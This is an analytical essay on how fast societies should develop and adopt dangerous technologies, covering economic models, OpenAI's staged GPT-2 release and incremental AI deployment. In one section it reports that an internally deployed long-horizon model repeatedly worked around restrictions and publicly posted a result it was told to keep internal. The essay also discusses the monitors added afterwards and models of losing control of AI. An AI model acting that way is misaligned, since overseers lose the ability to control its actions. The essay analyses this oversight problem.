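Nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a fact of physics that nobody knew in advance. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay on the dangers of very capable AI, reports that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a very simple bomb was possible. At least two people then produced plausible designs but apparently never built them, perhaps because they couldn't get the material. Some groups would use such a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, recruited more than 10,000 people and attacked the public with nerve gas.

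Drawing the balls slowly does not make a black one less likely. Suppose each major discovery has a one in 1,000 chance of being ruinous, whatever came before it. The chance of getting through 1,000 discoveries is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If people make discoveries half as fast, they will take twice as long to reach the thousandth, but their chance of surviving until then is still 37%. The extra time helps only if they use it to raise that chance, for example by building defences or checking a line of research before pursuing it.

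The calculation is too pessimistic where one discovery gives warning of another. According to Nielsen, scientists were working towards making mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in normal life. Some came to believe that immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, which could cause mass extinctions. Many of these scientists publicly gave up the work before anyone had made the bacteria. Researchers altering mousepox, a virus that infects mice, had less warning. They accidentally made a version that killed even vaccinated mice.

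Nielsen also considers the most common reply to Bostrom, that society can allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions, with exceptions such as asbestos and leaded petrol. But it works only if dangerous capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and if a defence is possible. Nielsen expects very capable AI to speed up discovery and reduce the expertise that a destructive group needs.

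Bostrom considers extremely effective policing, which stops people before they act, as a response to type 1 vulnerabilities. In the most extreme version, which he calls a "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Computers screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Addressing types 2a and 2b would instead require a world authority strong enough to restrain states.

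Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny. A government that could watch everyone could also stop any opposition before it began, so bad rulers might stay in power indefinitely. That would be an irrecoverable failure even if nobody died. Total surveillance is a terrible decision by Collingridge's standard, because people would be afraid to report its mistakes and would have little power to correct them.

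The panopticon might not work. If one person in a million wanted to use a black-ball technology, a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000 such people, and a system that stopped 99% of them would miss about 80. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, officers would have to investigate about eight million false alarms annually.

Controls less intrusive than watching everybody can work where a weapon needs a scarce ingredient. Governments guard enriched uranium, and Nielsen mentions screening for dangerous viral sequences and controlling the equipment for making biological material. These are much better first steps, though they would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

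### When trial and error works

These authors disagree less about what trial and error requires than about how often a dangerous technology meets the requirements.

| Author | Trial and error works when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge | People can find and fix mistakes quickly and cheaply | Units are large and slow to build, and much else depends on them |
| Perrow | Operators can understand a failure, or have time to stop it spreading | The system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled |
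| High-reliability researchers | Staff practise constantly and report their own mistakes | Practice is rare, or staff hide mistakes |
| Morone and Woodhouse | Errors are bearable and feedback is prompt and clear, or regulators can make them so | Nobody can contain the harm, or it appears too late |
| Wildavsky | Society can recover from the harm and learn from it | A small error could cause a catastrophe with no recovery |
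| Bostrom | Devastation is difficult to cause, or effective controls prevent it | One discovery makes devastation easy or rewarding, and nobody can stop those who would cause it |

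## Economic models of how fast to adopt a dangerous technology

A civilisation that faces a 1% chance of ruin every year has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years (0.99^50) and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every year, the civilisation has about a 98% chance of lasting forever, because its yearly risks add up to only 2%.

When the yearly risks are small, one formula covers both cases:

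chance of surviving for ever ≈ e^−(sum of all the yearly risks)

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum, and a falling risk doesn't guarantee that. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of lasting a million years is still about 87%. Unless someone is planning for the extremely distant future, how high the risk gets over the next century or two matters more than whether the sum is finite.

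Economists have used this arithmetic, and simpler models of learning, to work out how fast a society should develop or adopt a dangerous technology. Some models imply that it should move quickly and others that it should delay, mostly because their assumptions differ.

### Getting rich enough to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth usually makes long-run survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose a society must pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk to reach a safe one. It has a 60% chance of surviving if this takes 50 years, and a 78% chance if it moves twice as fast. Stopping halfway is the worst choice because the 1% yearly risk then continues forever.

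This only helps if there is a safe stage ahead. Their second model gives a reason to expect one, even if each new technology adds to the danger:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the most that society could consume with its current technology, and x is the share of this that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by spending money on protection or doing without risky products. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what society could consume and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves. The new technology alone would double the risk, but the added safety effort cuts that doubled risk to a quarter, so overall the risk halves. This works whenever β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could keep the risk down only by becoming poorer and poorer.

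Whether people choose to pay for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much benefit as the one before, so consumption can improve life only up to a limit. People near that limit would rather spend their money on staying alive than on consuming more.

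In this model, civilisation can last for ever only if γ is above 1. In that case, the yearly risk rises, peaks and eventually falls by a steady percentage each year. If γ is exactly 1, the risk eventually falls like the series above (a half, a third, a quarter), whose sum has no limit. If γ is below 1, the risk levels off above zero.

The simulation sets γ at 1.5, technological growth at 2% a year and today's risk at 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving forever is then about 65%. The yearly risk peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

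Faster growth reduces total risk partly because society spends less time at each level of danger. Society also gets richer faster, so it can afford safety sooner, and the prospect of a better future makes people more willing to protect it. But these gains are modest. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When speed makes things worse

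Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments always choose the best safety policy and that a lack of wealth is what limits safety. They also give a counterexample, in which protection improves with time regardless of technology and divides the danger by the square of the time elapsed. If the danger from technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows as time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

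This counterexample fits much of the history of adaptation better than the main model does. A lack of money did little to delay effective boiler inspection, and research on emergency cooling did not speed up when utilities ordered larger reactors. In such cases, growth hastens the danger more than it hastens the protection.

The result also depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from existing technology, moving through the dangerous stage faster lowers the total risk. If it comes from each new discovery, as in Bostrom's urn, speed alone does not change the total risk. But hurried researchers may check less. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk over the same set of discoveries doubles.

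In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage saying that this rate can be finite when haste makes experiments disproportionately dangerous, but is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. 2PM takes this to mean that leaders should express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". The 2024 version supports a narrower conclusion. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that growth lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

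Society can take safety measures later only if people are still in charge then. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that society may never take them if an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to the risk.

### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question, which is how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as:

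1% × value of a year of life < 10% × a year's consumption

Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is roughly $40,000, a ratio of about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast.

If γ is 1, the ratio doesn't reach ten until consumption has grown 55-fold, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after consumption rises by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk, the limit falls to five. The ratio for Americans is already higher than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

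When γ is 2, a second version of the model, where society takes the whole risk at once, finds that society should accept a risk of at most about 7% in exchange for immediate, infinite consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk. For an AI that only speeds up growth to 10% a year, the limit is 4.9%, but if it also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. This is because the benefits of consumption are capped, while the benefits of extra years of life are not capped in the same way.

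The 29% is hard to accept because the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people see them as very different, and only extinction would be irrecoverable. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

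Jones points out that someone with very little may reasonably want to take a bigger gamble than someone who is already comfortable. But people can't choose their own level of extinction risk, so a decision to go ahead or stop imposes one group's preference on the other.

Jones's results are compatible with those of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. If γ is above 1, a rich society will pay for safety, and for the same reason it will refuse to take large risks for more growth.

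### Waiting for news

Both these models assume the planner already knows how large the risk is. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, and society finds out by waiting. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average and reveals that the technology does more harm than good. Society then wants to go back to the old technology, but half of the sectors that have adopted the new one cannot.

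Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so "no news is good news". Society should start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as it grows more confident. In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and a disaster does between one and five times as much damage as a sector produces. Their formula gives these shares of the economy that should have adopted the new technology:

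| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that one is coming | Adoption if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Adoption if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. When the chance of a disaster halves, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector that adopts the technology. Each halving therefore allows more sectors to adopt it than the previous one did.

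More surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly than the slower-improving one. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so in a sector that can't switch back, the harm grows every year forever. The planner counts each year's gains and losses 4% less than those of the year before. The discounted total of permanent damage is then about 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and about 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The faster technology also has larger benefits, but delaying it by a few years loses only a small part of them.

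This result depends heavily on the numbers. The damage is so large in the second case because 3.8% is very close to 4%, and at growth rates of 4% or more the totals become infinite. The result also reverses if a disaster would do less harm than the technology does good, in which case society should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner. Even so, the model shows why rapid progress can justify more caution, since the harm from a mistake made now will keep growing.

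Private firms adopt a dangerous technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a firm bears only the square root of the damage it causes, so that damage of four times its output costs the firm only twice its output. By their formula, 92% of the economy would adopt the slower-improving technology after 30 years, but the best share would be 29%.

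A tax can correct this if the government can set it separately for each sector. A single rate fails when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, because the firms with those uses would still adopt first. Disinformation might be such a use for social media companies. The government could instead let the safer sectors decide for themselves and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until later.

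### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology while it waits, even if nobody uses it. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of the harms people expect from AI. A laboratory can test a drug because a patient's body reacts much as it will after the drug goes on sale. A laboratory can't easily show how a chatbot will change students' motivation over several years, or what a social media algorithm will do once millions of people have adjusted to it. For such harms, slower adoption may only delay their discovery.

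Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model with two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance of discovery. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per user in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 4. If both periods count equally, the best levels of adoption in the first period are:

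| Chance that AI is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If use teaches and adoption is reversible | If use teaches and adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there is a 26% chance that AI is harmful, it does slightly more harm than good on average. Society should still adopt AI if it can withdraw the technology later, because there is a 74% chance of finding that AI is harmless and enjoying the benefits in the second period. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should slow down and a mild pessimist should still try some AI to learn whether it is harmful.

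Gans is right that some harms appear only in use, but his model probably exaggerates how much use is needed to reveal them. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 would show up about 100 times in a trial with 100,000 people, so finding it doesn't require giving AI to the whole population. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. The case for wide adoption is stronger when a harm arises only because nearly everyone uses the technology, but the technology is also hardest to withdraw at that point.

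Use doesn't always reveal harm quickly. Leaded petrol was widely used for decades before its harm became clear. Under Gans's assumption, such wide use should have exposed the harm almost at once.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by waiting and by using it. A firm decides how far to expand the technology and can't shrink it again. The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator does, and it may gain more than society if things go well or lose less if they go badly. The regulator's best guarantee against the worst case is to cap how far the firm can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The cap limits a reckless firm. A firm that stays below the cap probably knows something worrying that the regulator doesn't, and society gains from its caution.

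*Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives another reason for a moderate pace: society can absorb only so much disruption at a time. If the gain from the technology is below a certain threshold, some gradual pace of adoption is better than adopting everything at once. Above it, the loss from delay outweighs the disruption it avoids.

### What the models leave out

| Model | What people can't undo | What the decision-maker knows | Who decides and who pays |
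|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | The ruin of civilisation | The size of the risk and how much safety effort reduces it | A planner decides for everyone, and everyone pays |
| Jones | Human extinction | The size of the risk | A planner decides for everyone, and everyone pays |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption, in half of the sectors that a disaster catches | Only the odds, until time reveals more | Firms decide unless the government steps in, and others pay part of the cost |
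| Gans | Adoption, in one of the two versions | Only the odds, until use reveals more | A planner decides, and society pays |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Any expansion of the technology | Only the odds, until time and use reveal more | A firm decides within the regulator's cap, and society may pay more than the firm |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and Jones's model both allow for total ruin, but their planners know the risk in advance. In the other three models, people start out ignorant of the risk, but they survive a disaster and can act on what they learn. None of the five models covers the hardest case, an irrecoverable failure whose probability nobody knows. Gans's argument for speed is weakest in that case, because the event that reveals the harm could itself be irrecoverable.

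*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to this case. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of control over AI, and the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. In its scenario, an AI laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month and delay progress by no more than a year, so the transition can take up to 30 months.

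Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about three months and the whole job about 17 months. That leaves some room for error, but if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both of the regulator's limits. If productivity is somewhat above that threshold, one plan that works is to do the safety research first and develop the AI afterwards. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

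These figures come from forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. They still show why the value of a delay depends on what the research achieves in that time. A year's delay could prevent most of the danger if the research is productive, but otherwise the world would face almost the same risk later.

Competition makes it harder to choose a good pace, because a firm that waits may lose its customers to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that would both lose all their future profits in the same disaster. The firms consider only these profits, not harm to the public. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, neither gains by racing, so both hold back even without government intervention. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

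Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful. They find that once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they would lose by it on average. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the firms in that model make a single decision and can't revise it. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, each firm can watch its rival and respond at any time, which makes holding back less risky. Restraint is harder to sustain in their model when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

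## The case for releasing AI in steps, 2019 to 2026

Gans's point that some harms appear only in use is close to the reason OpenAI gives for releasing its AI systems early. The company has made this argument in general terms since at least 2023. In 2019, it tried a cautious version of the idea with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before its text stopped making sense.

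### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it was worried about malicious uses. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this staged release left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

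Outside researchers used the time to test how convincing GPT-2's text was. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group surveyed by Cornell researchers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. People later rated the three larger versions for credibility, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 to 6.72 and then 6.91. The last increase was small enough that OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model. Measuring each version helped the company decide about the next, which is how incremental deployment should work.

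Work on defences went less well. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but it thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million messages, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written messages but also flag 49,500 human ones, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, only 9% would be wrong. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, so detectors would have to improve with each larger model to stay as accurate.

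OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Staged release also gained only limited time. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. Some developers followed OpenAI's example and held back their own largest versions. In 2022, Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, letting people use it online before publishing the model itself, but someone leaked the model after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

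Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy, so OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage of GPT-2's release but could not have taken back an earlier one. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, as ChatGPT does, the developer can change it or switch it off.

### Four reasons for releasing early

OpenAI set out its general case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The 2023 statement and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) combine four arguments that are easy to mistake for one.

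One argument for releasing AI in steps is that developers learn from real use. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, making it hard to plan without trying things. It wanted a tight loop of releasing a system, seeing what happens and correcting the next one.

Releasing AI in steps also gives the public and lawmakers experience with it. A legislator who has used a chatbot has some idea of what it can do before voting on a law about it. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI testified to the US Congress about machine-generated media, including text, so Congress heard about the technology while it was still fairly weak.

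People can start work on defences before anyone suffers harm. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it looks for ways to observe dangerous behaviour in secure test environments. The GPT-2 detector was an early attempt to prepare a defence in advance.

Finally, OpenAI hopes to avoid situations in which people have only one chance to get something right. If weaker systems fail first, developers can fix the problem before a stronger system has it. This works only if the weaker system fails in a similar way, and bridge designers found several times that a bigger structure can fail in a new way. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, calling lessons from earlier models useful "but not definitive" for later ones. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford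 Martin AI Governance Initiative said the method works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI would always release systems this way.

Of these four benefits, only public experience clearly requires a public release. A developer can learn a lot from its own staff or a few trusted testers, and can start on defences before anyone outside has the system. This becomes important as AI gets more powerful, and OpenAI agrees that the stakes rise. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it listed some alternatives, such as restricting a system to trusted users or releasing only the tools that an AI had developed. OpenAI did not say in either statement when this should happen, though in the later one it referred hard trade-offs to a separate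 policy, the Preparedness Framework.

### The argument for starting soon

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in 2023 and wrote that many at the company thought the safest path was to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers outside OpenAI, tries to make the strongest case for this view, although neither writer fully accepts it.

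They agree that a late start with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but doubt it is possible. Their main reason is compute overhang, meaning computing power that developers could use to train a model but haven't used yet. Suppose the available power doubles every year. Developers who use it as it arrives can train each year's model with twice as much as the last. If they all stop for three years, the next model can use eight times as much as the last, and society misses the steps in between.

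The essay adds that coordination was easier in 2023 than it would be later, because there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western, and most took the dangers seriously. It also argues that time is more useful once powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and lawmakers can see what they are regulating.

The value of a pause then depends on how much a month now is worth compared with a month later. One reader of the essay guessed that better methods contribute about as much to progress as better hardware. Hardware keeps improving during a pause, so a six-month pause now would leave about three fewer months later. On this guess, a pause helps unless a later month is worth more than twice as much. Another reader thought a later month was worth ten times as much for AI safety research, which would make the pause do more harm than good. Nobody has measured either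 number.

A more basic objection is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. OpenAI's own 2023 statement gives this some support. The company warned that an AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that the final stages would probably be fast even if the transition began slowly. Using up spare computing power early would not prevent this acceleration. The claim about coordination is also weaker now, since by early 2025 the leading Western companies had a serious Chinese rival in DeepSeek.

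### Release and competition

Each release also affects how soon the next one comes. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it. ChatGPT also brought OpenAI far more capital and helped turn it into a product company. Rivals can learn from a public model's answers. And if every company gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each will find it harder to wait.

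In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Such a race could defeat the purpose of releasing AI in small steps. Suppose lawmakers need 18 months to act on what they learn from a model. They would be ready for a next model due in two years, but if the release attracts enough money to bring that model forward by a year, they would act on the same lesson six months too late.

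The essay on short timelines answers that if the leader holds back, somebody else will release a similar system later, and the public will then face a larger jump. GPT-2 partly supports this, since several groups replicated it within six months. But most of the groups OpenAI knew about had heard of GPT-2 because OpenAI announced it, so the quick replication is poor evidence of what rivals would have done without the announcement. The objection about competition seems strongest against famous public releases like ChatGPT, and much weaker against quiet testing inside a company.

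### What GPT-2 showed

In 2025 OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AI would advance in a sudden jump, which had led it to treat systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz quotes an earlier version, in which OpenAI described the caution as "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in releasing GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reports that Brundage said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, exactly as its current philosophy recommends, and that this had not depended on expecting a sudden jump. Many security experts had thanked the company at the time. Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought the new account made concerns look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of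 imminent danger. When he left OpenAI, he had already written that neither the leading laboratories nor the world was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could still change its plan to publish the fourth, and in November it cited evidence from the earlier stages to explain its decision. OpenAI is right that the harm it feared did not appear in those nine months, but this doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, any more than a year without a fire shows that a household wasted its money on insurance. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the concerns look silly now, but that nobody understood what the effects might be when OpenAI had to decide.

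Some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt, and many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. If a developer warns the public about a system that turns out to be harmless, people may take its next warning less seriously. This drawback of early caution has to be weighed against the harm from publishing a dangerous system that nobody can recall.

### Continuous but too fast

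The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, written by a staff member who was not speaking for the whole institute. The reply objects that OpenAI treats continuous progress as if it were manageable. In the document under criticism, OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. Knowing that such a change is coming doesn't make it easy to cope with.

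The reply takes OpenAI to mean that centuries of change will happen in a few years. OpenAI predicts only when the transformation will start, so it could take longer. But the objection would still hold if the change were much slower. If 500 years' worth of change took 20 years, each year would bring 25 years' worth, and society would go through 75 years' worth in the three years it took to pass a law. At that speed, developers might still learn quickly enough to correct their next model, but a legislature almost certainly could not keep up.

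The reply also rejects scientific uncertainty as a reason to continue, because scientists can reason from existing evidence and have no duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. OpenAI says it tests dangerous behaviour in secure settings and tries to act before harm occurs, so its method is less reckless than the reply suggests. But the method still relies on recognising in time which experiment is too dangerous to run.

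Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He supported incremental deployment for the models of 2025, but only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop. He also distinguished open deployment from closed deployment, in which a developer limits who can use the system and so has better options if something goes wrong.

### Failures inside OpenAI in 2026

The best evidence that releasing AI in steps works comes from an internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help. A limited number of people at the company were using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around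 it. In some cases each action looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

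This is a good example of what advocates of small steps promise. The tests before deployment missed a problem, a limited deployment revealed it, and OpenAI corrected it before giving more people access. More laboratory testing might eventually have found the problem, but OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks, and it didn't yet know what to look for.

The evidence that the correction worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no numbers for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes. It made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Even without the new safeguards, the model might not have repeated its old behaviour in the replays. A few weeks without a serious failure also prove little about rare failures. By the arithmetic used earlier for reactors, 300 sessions without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about one in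 100 per session. Any failures the monitor missed would also go uncounted, which matters because the model had found ways around earlier controls.

OpenAI was also judging its own work. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board could choose who gets early access to a new model, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report unflattering results. Such a board could have checked which of the missed actions were really minor.

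One of the failures had effects outside the company. The model posted a result on a public website, although its instructions were to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people and a rival company's model had already built on the result, a harmless improvement in how to train small language models. If the result had been dangerous, the withdrawal would have come too late, even though the deployment was limited and monitored.

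### Developers learning and society adapting

OpenAI could respond quickly because its staff saw the failures, knew which model had caused them, and could switch it off and retrain it without anyone else's permission. In Collingridge's terms, the decision was easy to correct. A society facing a harmful technology rarely has these advantages, and with leaded petrol it had none.

OpenAI also made almost all of its changes to its own model or the controls around it, so few of them count as adaptation, and they would protect nobody if another developer's model failed in the same way. The July account shows that a developer can learn from small failures, but it is almost no evidence that society adapts to them, because most people knew nothing about these failures until OpenAI had dealt with them.

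Other developers can now use the lesson, and OpenAI says it published the account partly to help them prepare. American utilities did a worse job of sharing lessons about their relief valves before Three Mile Island. But OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and a company with more to hide could have said nothing.

The benefits OpenAI hopes for also conflict with each other. As models become more dangerous, it makes sense to keep the early stages inside the company, where a mistake is easier to contain. The developer keeps learning, but the public gets less of the experience that OpenAI promised in 2023. If a model stays inside for a year and comes out much stronger than the last public one, the public will see one large jump even though the developer saw a series of small steps.

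## How much time society gets and how it uses it

People outside the company that runs an AI system can reduce the harm it does, even though they usually can't retrain it or switch it off. How well they do this depends on how long they have and how quickly they act.

Bernardi and colleagues break the route from an AI capability to its harm into five steps: a developer builds the capability (development), it spreads (diffusion), somebody uses it harmfully (use), the use does immediate harm (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact). Companies and regulators can limit development and diffusion by changing what a system can do or who can get it. Adaptation works on the last three steps, which match the three factors of expected loss. Bernardi and colleagues call the responses to these steps avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

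Limits on developing and spreading a technology tend to weaken with time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing power. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards cheaply.

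### A faked recording, step by step

One of Bernardi and colleagues' examples is election manipulation. Suppose a company develops a program that imitates voices, and copies spread. Shortly before a close election, someone uses it to fake a recording in which a candidate tells supporters that the vote has moved to the next day. The recording reaches 100,000 supporters, and 5% believe it, so 5,000 people miss the vote. The candidate would have won by 2,000 votes and instead loses by 3,000. The impact is a government that most voters didn't want, and perhaps unrest when people learn that the recording was fake.

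Avoidance could include criminal penalties, or social networks that make users prove they are human to shut out automated accounts. If avoidance halved the audience, 2,500 people would still miss the vote and the candidate would lose by 500. A defence that halved the share of believers, such as a public warning, would have the same result on its own. With both in place, 1,250 people would miss the vote and the candidate would win by 750. If these measures fail, the remedy is an open investigation and, in an extreme case, a new election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes, for reasons unrelated to AI.

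Defences can go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in December 2026 that American adults could identify AI-generated images from early versions of the Midjourney image generator about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A campaign that taught voters to spot fakes by eye would have lost most of its value within a few years. It might also backfire, because a politician can more easily dismiss a real recording when the public expects fakes. Records of a genuine photograph's origin and edits should stay useful longer, since they don't depend on fakes looking wrong.

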